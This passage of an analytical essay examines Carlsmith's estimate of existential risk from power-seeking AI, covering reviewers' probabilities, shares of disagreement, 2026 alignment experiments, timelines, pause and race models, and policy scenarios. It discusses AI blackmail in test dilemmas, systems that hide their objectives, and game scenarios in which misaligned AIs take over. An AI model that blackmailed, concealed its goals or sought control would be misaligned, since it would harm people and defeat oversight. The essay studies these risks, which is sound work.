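At the other extreme, Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave 85% for Timelines, 95% for Alignment difficulty and 95% for everything after it. Soares thinks that any system able to do very hard engineering, such as designing working nanomachines, must focus its thinking on what will happen in the real world, and that this amounts to planning in pursuit of an objective. He thinks we are nowhere close to the mastery of AI internals needed to make such a system defer to humans "all the way down". Carlsmith wondered whether a system could do the engineering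 in a more mechanical way, like a squirrel that hides nuts for the winter but takes no other steps to survive it. Soares agreed that this would be the best way around the problem, but didn't expect it to be feasible.

Wallace's 30% rests on nearly the opposite intuition, that learning to build APS systems will be closely tied to learning how their goals work. On that view, people who can build a dangerous system will already know much of what they need to make it safe.

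Alignment difficulty explains only part of Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith. Raising Carlsmith's 40% for that step to 95% increases the product of his estimates only from 5.1% to 12%, and most of the remaining gap to Soares's 77% comes from the later steps. Soares expects people to respond so badly that they would fail even if alignment were not very hard.

### How much of the spread comes from alignment

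The ten complete rows are enough to calculate each premise's share of spread. Carlsmith's table doesn't include this calculation, so the shares here are new arithmetic on its numbers. Write p₁ to p₆ for one person's six answers and P for their product. In natural logs, the share of premise i is

share of i = Cov(ln pᵢ, ln P) / Var(ln P)

The variance in the denominator measures how much the totals differ between people. The covariance in the numerator measures how much the answers to one premise rise and fall with the totals. The six covariances add up to the variance, so the shares add up to 100%. When answers to two premises rise and fall together, the formula assigns half of the joint effect to each premise.

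For Alignment difficulty, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the log of each answer. Carlsmith's 40% becomes −0.916 and Thorstad's 0.1% becomes −6.908. The ten logs average −1.292.
2. Do the same for the products. Carlsmith's is −2.969, Thorstad's is −15.327, and the average is −4.281.
3. For each person, multiply the two distances from the average. Carlsmith's are 0.375 and 1.313, which multiply to 0.49. Thorstad's are −5.616 and −11.046, which multiply to 62.04.
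4. Average the ten results. They add up to 74.1, so the covariance is 7.41.
5. Divide by the variance of ln P, which is 15.67. The share is 7.41 / 15.67, or 47%.

The other premises work in the same way.

| Premise | Share, all ten people | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 47% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
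| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 11% |

Alignment difficulty clearly leads when all ten people are included. Without Thorstad, it ties with Disempowerment, and Timelines is not far behind. Thorstad alone accounts for 62 of the 74 points in step 4 and 78% of the variation in the totals. Timelines looks unimportant in the first column largely because Thorstad gave one of the higher answers for it despite having by far the lowest total.

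Thorstad has this influence because the log scale measures ratios, so very low answers count heavily. In percentage points, Garfinkel's 0.4% and Thorstad's 0.00002% are less than half a point apart, while Kokotajlo's product is 43 points above Garfinkel's. On the log scale, Thorstad's answer is about twice as far from Garfinkel's as Kokotajlo's is.

Even Alignment difficulty's lead in the first column depends on how low Thorstad's probability for it was. If he had answered 1% instead of 0.1% and changed nothing else, Disempowerment would lead by 42% to 37%. Both answers mean roughly "almost certainly not", and I doubt that anyone can reliably tell them apart on a question like this.

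We can compare the premises without logs by varying one at a time and holding the others at Carlsmith's values. Moving Alignment difficulty from 15% to 80%, the range given by everyone except Thorstad, raises the total from 1.9% to 10.3%. Moving Disempowerment across its range, 20% to 95%, raises it from 2.6% to 12.2%. No other premise changes the total by more than about 6 percentage points. The reviewers' table is therefore good evidence that Alignment difficulty is one of the two most important premises, but not that it is the most important. The exercises with superforecasters and with Bates's respondents support its importance less strongly, since alignment explained little of the disagreement in either.

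### What alignment research in 2026 adds

The reviewers had very little experimental evidence about training AI agents to behave well, and there is now much more. By Bayes' rule, this evidence would have to be about four times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true to lower Carlsmith's 40% to Garfinkel's 15%. Lowering the 40% to Thorstad's 0.1% would require evidence nearly 700 times as likely if the premise is false, and raising it to Soares's 95% would require evidence about 28 times as likely if the premise is true.

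The most encouraging results come from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas like the blackmail test. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then tried conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These look much less like the test, where the AI itself has to act, but 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In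 a smaller model, the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

This is some evidence for Garfinkel's view that feedback can teach a general aversion to bad behaviour. It bears less on Carlsmith's main worry, because a system hiding its objectives would also pass these tests. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions by Claude, and that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models become more capable. Suppose we judge their results one and a half times as likely if Alignment difficulty is false as if it is true. The premise's probability would fall from 40% to 31%, and Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to about 4%. I would not lower them much further on this evidence.

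OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a similar attempt to shape a model with documents before its final training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details nobody understands well yet. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training Claude on dilemmas similar to the test improved its behaviour on the test, but not on separate automated audits.

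Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if each had first been trained on documents about a different specification of how it should behave. This may help explain the mixed record. Developers have some control over what a model learns from its alignment training, but good examples alone don't determine it. Together, these findings offset some of the optimism from Kutasov and colleagues, and I would leave the premise between 30% and 40%.

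Automated research could matter more in the long run, because the premise concerns how much harder aligned systems will be to build by 2070, and AI may do much of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of Claude agents ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception and power-seeking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the agents' leading method improved on the untrained model in a benchmark they had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

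The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed any. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

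Their results show that AI can make alignment work much cheaper when a benchmark can measure success. They deliberately chose such problems and left out harder ones, such as finding information a model has but doesn't reveal. Detecting hidden objectives seems more like the problems they left out, so for now I would change the probability of the premise by only a few percentage points. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automation could even make things worse. Without any intention to deceive, AI agents might produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous system is safe, and developers who believed it would deploy the system.

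## The case that timing matters most

Better alignment methods, whether people or AI agents find them, help only if they arrive before a dangerous system does. This makes timing seem like the main driver of risk, but that could mean two things. The first is that the later advanced AI arrives, the lower the risk. The second is that risk depends on the order of events, particularly whether someone solves alignment before a misaligned system causes a catastrophe. AI progress since 2021 has removed most of the support for the first claim. The second has held up better, though the models behind it differ enormously in how much a year changes the risk.

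### The date of advanced AI

In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. People who build AI now talk about timelines of a few years. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a higher bar than Carlsmith's. In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of a weaker form of AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

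Some forecasters outside the companies expect even faster progress. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median of July 2027 for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even if these forecasts are decades too early, the systems would still arrive before Carlsmith's deadline.

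So it is reasonable to set Timelines to 1. Carlsmith's product then rises from 5.1% to 7.9%, and the superforecasters' product rises from 0.21% to 0.26%. The proportional increase is larger for reviewers who doubted that the systems would come by 2070. Aschenbrenner gave Timelines only 25%, so his product quadruples, but it is still only 2.1%.

If everyone sets an input to 1, that input cannot explain why their totals differ. The table shows the earlier shares for the nine people other than Thorstad next to new shares, calculated the same way but with Timelines set to 1.

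| Premise | Share of spread, original answers | Share of spread, Timelines at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 0% |
| Incentives | 2% | 4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 27% |
| High-impact failures | 17% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 26% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 13% |

High-impact failures moves into first place mainly because of the first anonymous reviewer, who gave the highest probability of the nine for Timelines (90%) and the lowest for High-impact failures (10%). The high answer had partly offset the low one. Without that reviewer, High-impact failures would account for only 15% of the spread, and Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment for about 35% each. The new ranking depends too much on one reviewer to be reliable, but Timelines has dropped out of it with or without that reviewer.

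The date could still matter through Carlsmith's other premises. His probabilities for them cover AI arriving at any time before 2070, including dates that would have left decades for alignment research. If AI arrives in 2028, Alignment difficulty should probably be higher than 40%. Raising it to 60%, as an illustration, would increase the total from 7.9% to 11.9%, a bigger increase than the change to Timelines produced. Early arrival also leaves about forty years for the remaining premises to come true before 2070. Changing only Timelines misses both effects, although the first depends less on the date than on whether alignment research succeeds before AI arrives.

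### Whether alignment comes first

Bates modelled the order of events directly in 2023, in an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Bates objected that Carlsmith didn't model quite the right question, because a catastrophe that would have happened in 2060 won't happen if somebody solves alignment in 2050.

The model therefore has three sequences of events running at once. The first follows steps taken from Carlsmith and leads to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The second leads to a solution to alignment. The third leads to some other disaster, such as a pandemic, an asteroid impact, a permanent totalitarian government or the deliberate use of AI for mass killing. Bates ran the model thousands of times, drawing dates at random from the answers to the 2022 survey. Whichever sequence finished first decided the outcome of the run. Bates kept the probabilities of the steps fixed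 at their survey averages, so only the change in structure could affect the result.

Including the competing sequences lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Something else came first in about a third of the runs that would otherwise have ended in this kind of catastrophe. (One passage of the essay mistakenly calls the change an increase of about 30%.) The overall risk of disaster fell by less, since quite a lot of the probability moved to other disasters.

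The typical respondent thought alignment would come slightly too late. The median date was 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe, depending on how Bates asked the question, and 2060 for alignment. A model that used only those medians would always put catastrophe first. But about 20% of responses put alignment first, and drawing dates at random takes those answers into account.

When Bates then moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved. Bates estimated that each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support that judgement. Even this 46-year delay changed the risk by less than the factor of 2.5 that, on Carlsmith's numbers, comes from becoming certain about either Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment.

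In Bates's model, earlier AI leaves less time to solve alignment first, but because the probabilities are fixed, it doesn't make alignment harder, deployment more careless or containment weaker. However soon AI arrives, the risk can only rise back towards 9.8%. The result therefore doesn't include the danger that people will make worse decisions in a rushed transition.

Bates acknowledged other weaknesses in the model, chiefly that it treats alignment as solved in a single step. The model has no alignment solution until that moment, and then the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. Bates later thought this definition too strict, since people might accept a solution that cut the risk to a known and tolerable level. In an exploratory version, a reliable test for misalignment could also avert catastrophe if it came before anyone gave AI high-stakes work. This significantly reduced the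 probability of catastrophe further, and Bates guessed that plausibly modelling alignment in several steps might halve the risk again.

Some of the survey's questions were also ambiguous, and Bates assumed that people who gave no date for alignment thought it impossible. Bates acknowledged that the model couldn't represent governments changing how much they spend on alignment, and that money or expertise, rather than time, might limit progress on alignment.

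That last doubt has become more serious now that AI agents can do some alignment research. If better AI helps solve alignment sooner, then delaying AI also delays part of the solution, and a year of delay helps less than Bates's model implies.

### What a year of delay is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a model in which protection comes from safety research rather than from the passage of time. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

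The danger at any moment is a hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

h is the danger from using a model of the current capability, and k is the danger from each further gain in capability. Both increase as AI improves. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces the danger from every later model. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.386. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

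Pausing for a month therefore has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is the knowledge gained in that month (m) multiplied by all the hazard still ahead (A), and the cost is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month (w):

value of a month = m × A − w

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117, enough to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. The value falls as development continues and turns negative after month 15.9, because by then the current model is itself dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent.

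The size of the benefit comes from an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In the same example, strict safety rules cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treated those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause gave 40%. So the model isn't evidence that a 12-month pause lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. The example's numbers also come from a group with a particular view. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both work on the group's forecasting model, gave the two highest totals in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers.

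The sensitivity results are more informative than the headline figures. The table shows how many percentage points each of three policies takes off the 75% risk. Each policy delays a milestone by up to a year. A negative number means the policy raises the risk.

| Assumption about safety research | Pause, freed computing power goes to safety | Pause, all computing power serves customers | AI research must use older models |
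|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main scenario | 54.8 | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| A quarter as productive | 20.8 | 6.4 | −12.1 |
| Half as productive | 35.0 | 8.2 | −6.4 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 65.5 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
| Half of what is learned still helps with the strongest models | 41.9 | 9.5 | −0.1 |

The same amount of delay can lower the risk by as much as 65.5 percentage points or even raise it. The risk also depends heavily on what developers do with the time. In the main scenario, a year's pause leaves the risk at about 63% if all the computing power goes to customers, and at about 20% if the freed power goes to safety. In a more extreme plan, a company spends the first year entirely on safety, then repeats its normal development while still giving safety most of its computing power. This plan leaves the risk at 2%, but customers get no service for 30 months.

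A rule requiring AI research to use older models does badly because it slows progress most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. If safety research produced nothing, the rule would raise the risk by 16.8 points. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. That benefit disappears if faster progress is itself more dangerous than Gan assumes.

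Gan also doubled the takeoff to 36 months, and nearly all the comparisons between policies kept their direction, so they don't depend much on the length of the takeoff. But Gan reset the other inputs so that full speed still carried a 75% risk. The check therefore can't show whether a slower takeoff is safer, which is the main question for anyone who believes that timing drives the risk.

Giving Gan and Bates a similar starting risk makes them easier to compare. If full speed carried a 10% risk and a year's pause cut the total hazard in the same proportion as in Gan's scenario, the risk would fall to 3.8%, a reduction of about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in Bates. Some of this sixtyfold difference comes from when the year falls. Bates averages over years in which AI may be nowhere near dangerous, while Gan's year comes just before nearly all the danger. The rest depends on how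 much a year of safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Timing has a large effect in Gan's model only because Gan assumes that extra time helps alignment a lot, so the result supports the importance of alignment difficulty almost as much as that of timing.

### How much delay developers could buy

Anthropic provided a real case for applying these estimates when it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely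 more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

In the AI Futures Project's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A delay of two or three days would reduce the estimated risk by less than a thousandth of a percentage point at Bates's rate, and by 0.2 to 0.3 points at Gan's rate for the start of the takeoff.

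Those figures cover only the change in date, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to change the order of events. If better security and alignment work is in place before the new model exists, the delay may help even if dangerous capabilities arrive in the same week as before, but no published quantitative model estimates that benefit.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect on the date. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence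 by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A waiting period is also a mild form of the older-models rule in Gan's table, the policy that could raise the risk if safety research was unproductive.

A cap on computing power would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up longer-lasting controls.

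Uncertainty about the forecasts is larger than any of these delays. ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's model so that AI would improve more slowly at judging whether research has real value, a skill that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. Changing that one disputed assumption moved the forecast arrival of AI better than top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is about five times the delay from a 60-day waiting period.

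People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Another of Gan's models, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), fits Lifland's view better. When companies in the model coordinate and can take as long as they like, they stretch an 18-month takeoff to 69 months and the risk falls to 4%. With a 12-month limit on delay, the risk is 47%.

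The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause, which may be hard to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that can each cheat in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster, and the other has less time to respond. With Gan's illustrative inputs, both countries would have reason to keep to the agreement for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never becomes worthwhile.

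## The case that deployment incentives and competition matter most

A pause between two countries needs monitoring because each fears that the other will race ahead. Incentives, the premise that sounds most like this kind of rivalry, has ranked low so far, with a small swing and a small share of spread. Yet many people think such rivalry, between companies as well as countries, is the root of the whole problem.

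### Why Incentives scores so low

The incentives premise adds little to the spread of catastrophe estimates because people mostly agree about it. Bates's respondents gave it an average probability of 97%, and the superforecasters' median was 90%.

Their agreement doesn't measure how much the risk would change if the incentives changed. Cutting off oxygen puts out a fire, even though oxygen doesn't explain why one building burned down and its neighbour didn't. If narrower AI tools turned out to do the same work for less money, and the 97% fell by half, the total from Bates's survey would also fall by half, from 18.7% to 9.4%. Testing each premise by raising it to 100% misses this effect, because a premise at 97% can barely rise.

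Halving any other premise would have the same effect, so this isn't a reason to rank Incentives first, but we shouldn't rank it last just because it accounts for little of the spread. The agreement could even count against its practical importance if people gave such high answers because they think the incentives are nearly impossible to weaken, but Bates didn't ask them about that.

The other reason for the low score is that competition acts mostly through the later premises, for instance when a developer that fears losing cuts back on testing or ignores a warning. Suppose that weaker competition left Incentives at Carlsmith's 80% but lowered Alignment difficulty from 40% to 30%, High-impact failures from 65% to 45% and Disempowerment from 40% to 30%. The lower figures are invented. Each change alone would reduce the total by no more than about a third, but together they would reduce it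 from 5.1% to 2.0%. A calculation that changes one premise at a time would attribute none of that reduction to competition.

Some of the reviewers' disagreement about competition probably affects their estimates for those later premises too. Lifland thought Carlsmith gave too little weight to the problems that many actors create. The first anonymous reviewer thought the comparison with climate change was misleading, because far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems than can emit carbon. Their different views on the number of competitors may therefore explain some of the gap between their answers on High-impact failures, though nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the anonymous reviewer's faith in warning shots.

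### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

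Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and skimping on safety is a good way to get ahead.

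In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the benefit is ε × s × e / µ.
- Its AI becomes more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the cost is ε/n.

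The teams stop cutting safety when further cuts would do them as much harm as good, which happens at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

Suppose two teams compete with e and µ both equal to 1. If both start at total safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 from the better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the added danger. Both teams therefore keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain from another 0.01 cut has fallen to 0.005 and no longer exceeds the loss. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but half of all races now end in disaster.

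Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

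Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, with enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of skill µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. But if teams already know their own capabilities and don't much mind losing, telling them their rivals' capabilities can reduce the danger, as it does in the table when enmity is 0.5.

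This is the strongest quantitative case that competition matters most. Moderate changes to enmity and the number of teams are enough to move the risk in the first column from 0% to 80%. A team with no rivals would choose total safety, so none of the danger comes from a technical problem that the teams cannot solve.

The main weakness of this case is the model's assumption that anyone willing to go slowly can be completely safe. Kokotajlo has a similar view of the tradeoff between safety and speed. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he compares alignment to seat belts and airbags, which add to the cost of a car, and says that an aligned superintelligence is probably impossible if developers go at maximum speed. But he isn't sure that even a decade would be long enough to align one.

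A small extension to the race model adds a chance that nobody knows how to align the system, in which case even full precautions fail. This chance shrinks every team's possible gains by the same proportion, so the teams choose the same s as before. If the chance is 40%, with two teams and e and µ at 1, the risk is 70% with the race and 40% without it. If the chance is 90%, the risk is 95% with the race and 90% without it. The harder alignment is, the less ending the race reduces the risk, unless ending it also gives researchers time to solve the problem.

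Nobody has measured e or µ for real AI companies, so the model is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size. In the model, teams also know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are, so a real developer that underestimated the danger would cut more corners than the formulas imply.

### Estimates that depend on political will

The other numerical evidence comes from people who have estimated the risk separately for more and less cautious worlds. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this for the risk of an AI takeover. He considers five scenarios, from most to least cautious. In the first, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. In the second, the US government secures one to three years. In the third, a leading company spends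 a lead of a few months on safety. In the fourth, a small team at a company works on safety with limited computing power, and in the fifth, almost nobody is trying.

He estimates the risk at 7% in the most cooperative scenario (Plan A), about 45% in the scenario with the small team (Plan D), and 75% in the least cooperative (Plan E). These are one person's judgments rather than a model's output. They still imply that the scenario affects risk far more than any ranking of Incentives would suggest, since the risk in Plan D is more than six times the risk in Plan A.

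The gap has since narrowed. In 2026, Greenblatt worked on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt now estimates the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk by 26 percentage points, compared with 38 before. That is still a large effect, but the size of Greenblatt's revision within a year suggests that these estimates are quite uncertain.

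Kokotajlo's estimates are similar. He told 80,000 Hours that the probability of total catastrophe is roughly 15% under Plan A, and that loss of control is more likely than not if companies and countries keep racing as they do now. He and Greenblatt worked on the same project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

One careful company might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a strategy for a responsible developer with a lead of 1 to 12 months, whose leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 was a much smaller step of the same kind. Even with the longer slowdown, misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, according to the summary, because the developer has so little time before a less careful rival overtakes it. If this judgment is right, the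 main difficulty is competition between developers rather than the leading developer's attitude.

But political will changes several things at once. Plan A includes a long delay, research transparency and much more safety work, so weaker competition can't explain all of its lower risk, and a good part of the reduction supports the case for timing equally well. Plan A would also publish the companies' research and let more of them catch up with the leader, although in the race model extra information and extra teams usually increase the danger. Plan A's agreement is enforced, so a company that learns its rival is close behind can't respond by speeding up. Without enforcement, the same transparency might do harm.

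Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written. In comments collected in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that humans working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the plan's best hope is that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down development altogether. On that view, cooperation would help mainly by making it possible to stop, which fits the case in the extended race model where alignment is close to hopeless.

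### The policy and the world that adopts it

A conditional estimate also mixes the effect of a policy with the kind of world in which people adopt it. A world in which the United States and China reach a strict agreement probably has unusually competent governments, which might have handled AI better even without it.

The distortion can be large. In a hypothetical example, half of all possible worlds have competent governments and a 10% risk of takeover, while the other half have incompetent governments and a 50% risk. Competent governments reach an agreement 60% of the time and incompetent ones 5% of the time, but the agreement has no effect on the risk. About 92% of the worlds with an agreement then have competent governments, so the average risk is 13% in those worlds and 38% in the worlds without one. Comparing the two figures would suggest that the agreement had cut the risk by 25 percentage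 points, nearly the same as the gap between Greenblatt's current estimates for Plans A and D.

The bias can also go the other way. Governments may agree to slow down only after a frightening accident, or after researchers find that alignment is harder than they hoped. Worlds with an agreement would then be more dangerous to begin with, and the comparison would make the agreement look less useful than it is. There is no obvious way to tell which bias is larger. Greenblatt may have tried to allow for both, but readers can't tell from the estimates alone how much of each gap he thinks the policy causes.

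An analyst can avoid the problem by imposing the agreement instead of waiting to see which worlds adopt it. Kokotajlo's group has done a rough version of this in tabletop games, where people play governments, companies and the AIs themselves. In around 10 of about 100 games, the players started from the assumption that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average. In roughly two of them, though, the players limited computing power without making research transparent, and alignment work went slowly. A new government then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

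The standard games, which began without an agreement, included an example of how competition affected decisions after the Incentives stage. AIs at several companies warned widely that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The human executives ordered them to go faster because otherwise a rival would win.

Ten games is a small sample, and the person playing the AIs often decided whether they were aligned, which is what a risk estimate has to predict. So the games are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, but not for estimating how much risk it would remove.

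Leverage also depends on whether anyone can bring the change about. The AI Futures Project estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen, and Greenblatt supports it but has called it unlikely. If a campaign made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the overall risk would fall by about 0.26 points on his current numbers, or by 0.13 if the agreement itself causes only half the difference in risk between the two plans. In 2025, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, where staff and leaders inside AI companies matter most, even though Plan A had by far the lowest risk.

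## The case that the model's structure matters more than any input

Most of the calculations so far have kept Carlsmith's six steps and changed the numbers assigned to them. On one view, the estimate depends less on any one premise than on decisions about how to fit the steps together and how to turn a range of opinions into a single figure.

The estimates below are new calculations from the published table. They all use answers from the same ten people, Carlsmith and the nine reviewers who answered every question, and differ only in how those answers are combined.

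| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's six answers, then take the mean of the ten totals | 10.6% |
| Take the median answer to each premise, then multiply the six medians | 8.9% |
| Multiply each person's six answers, then take the median of the ten totals | 4.3% |
| Multiply each person's six answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.5% |

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. It gives a lot of weight to totals very close to zero. Leaving out Thorstad's 0.00002% raises it from 1.5% to about 5%, but raises the ordinary mean only from 10.6% to 11.8%.

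The highest figure in the table is about seven times the lowest. By comparison, becoming certain of any one premise raises Carlsmith's product by a factor of 2.5 at most, although enough doubt about one premise can bring it close to zero.

### The 2023 MTAIR model

The model that Martin, Chrisman and Englander published in 2023 lets people experiment with choices like these. It contains about 150 objects, such as inputs, formulas and results. Users can enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises or select the answers of any of his reviewers.

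The reviewers disagreed so much that Martin and his colleagues doubted any average of their answers would be credible, so they added meta-uncertainty, a probability distribution over the probability estimates. For each premise, the model converts the reviewers' answers to log odds and fits a bell curve to them, which gives a logit-normal distribution. It then draws one value for each premise, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. Users can also keep the reviewers' spread but centre it on one person's answers.

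The model also includes outside views, which are based on how similar claims have fared rather than on the details of Carlsmith's argument. One compares the arrival of AI to that of humans, a new species that displaced many other animals. Others are based on past predictions of human extinction, past predictions about transformative technology, the general record of futurism, and the likelihood that this century is the most important in history. Users decide how much risk each comparison implies and how much weight to give it.

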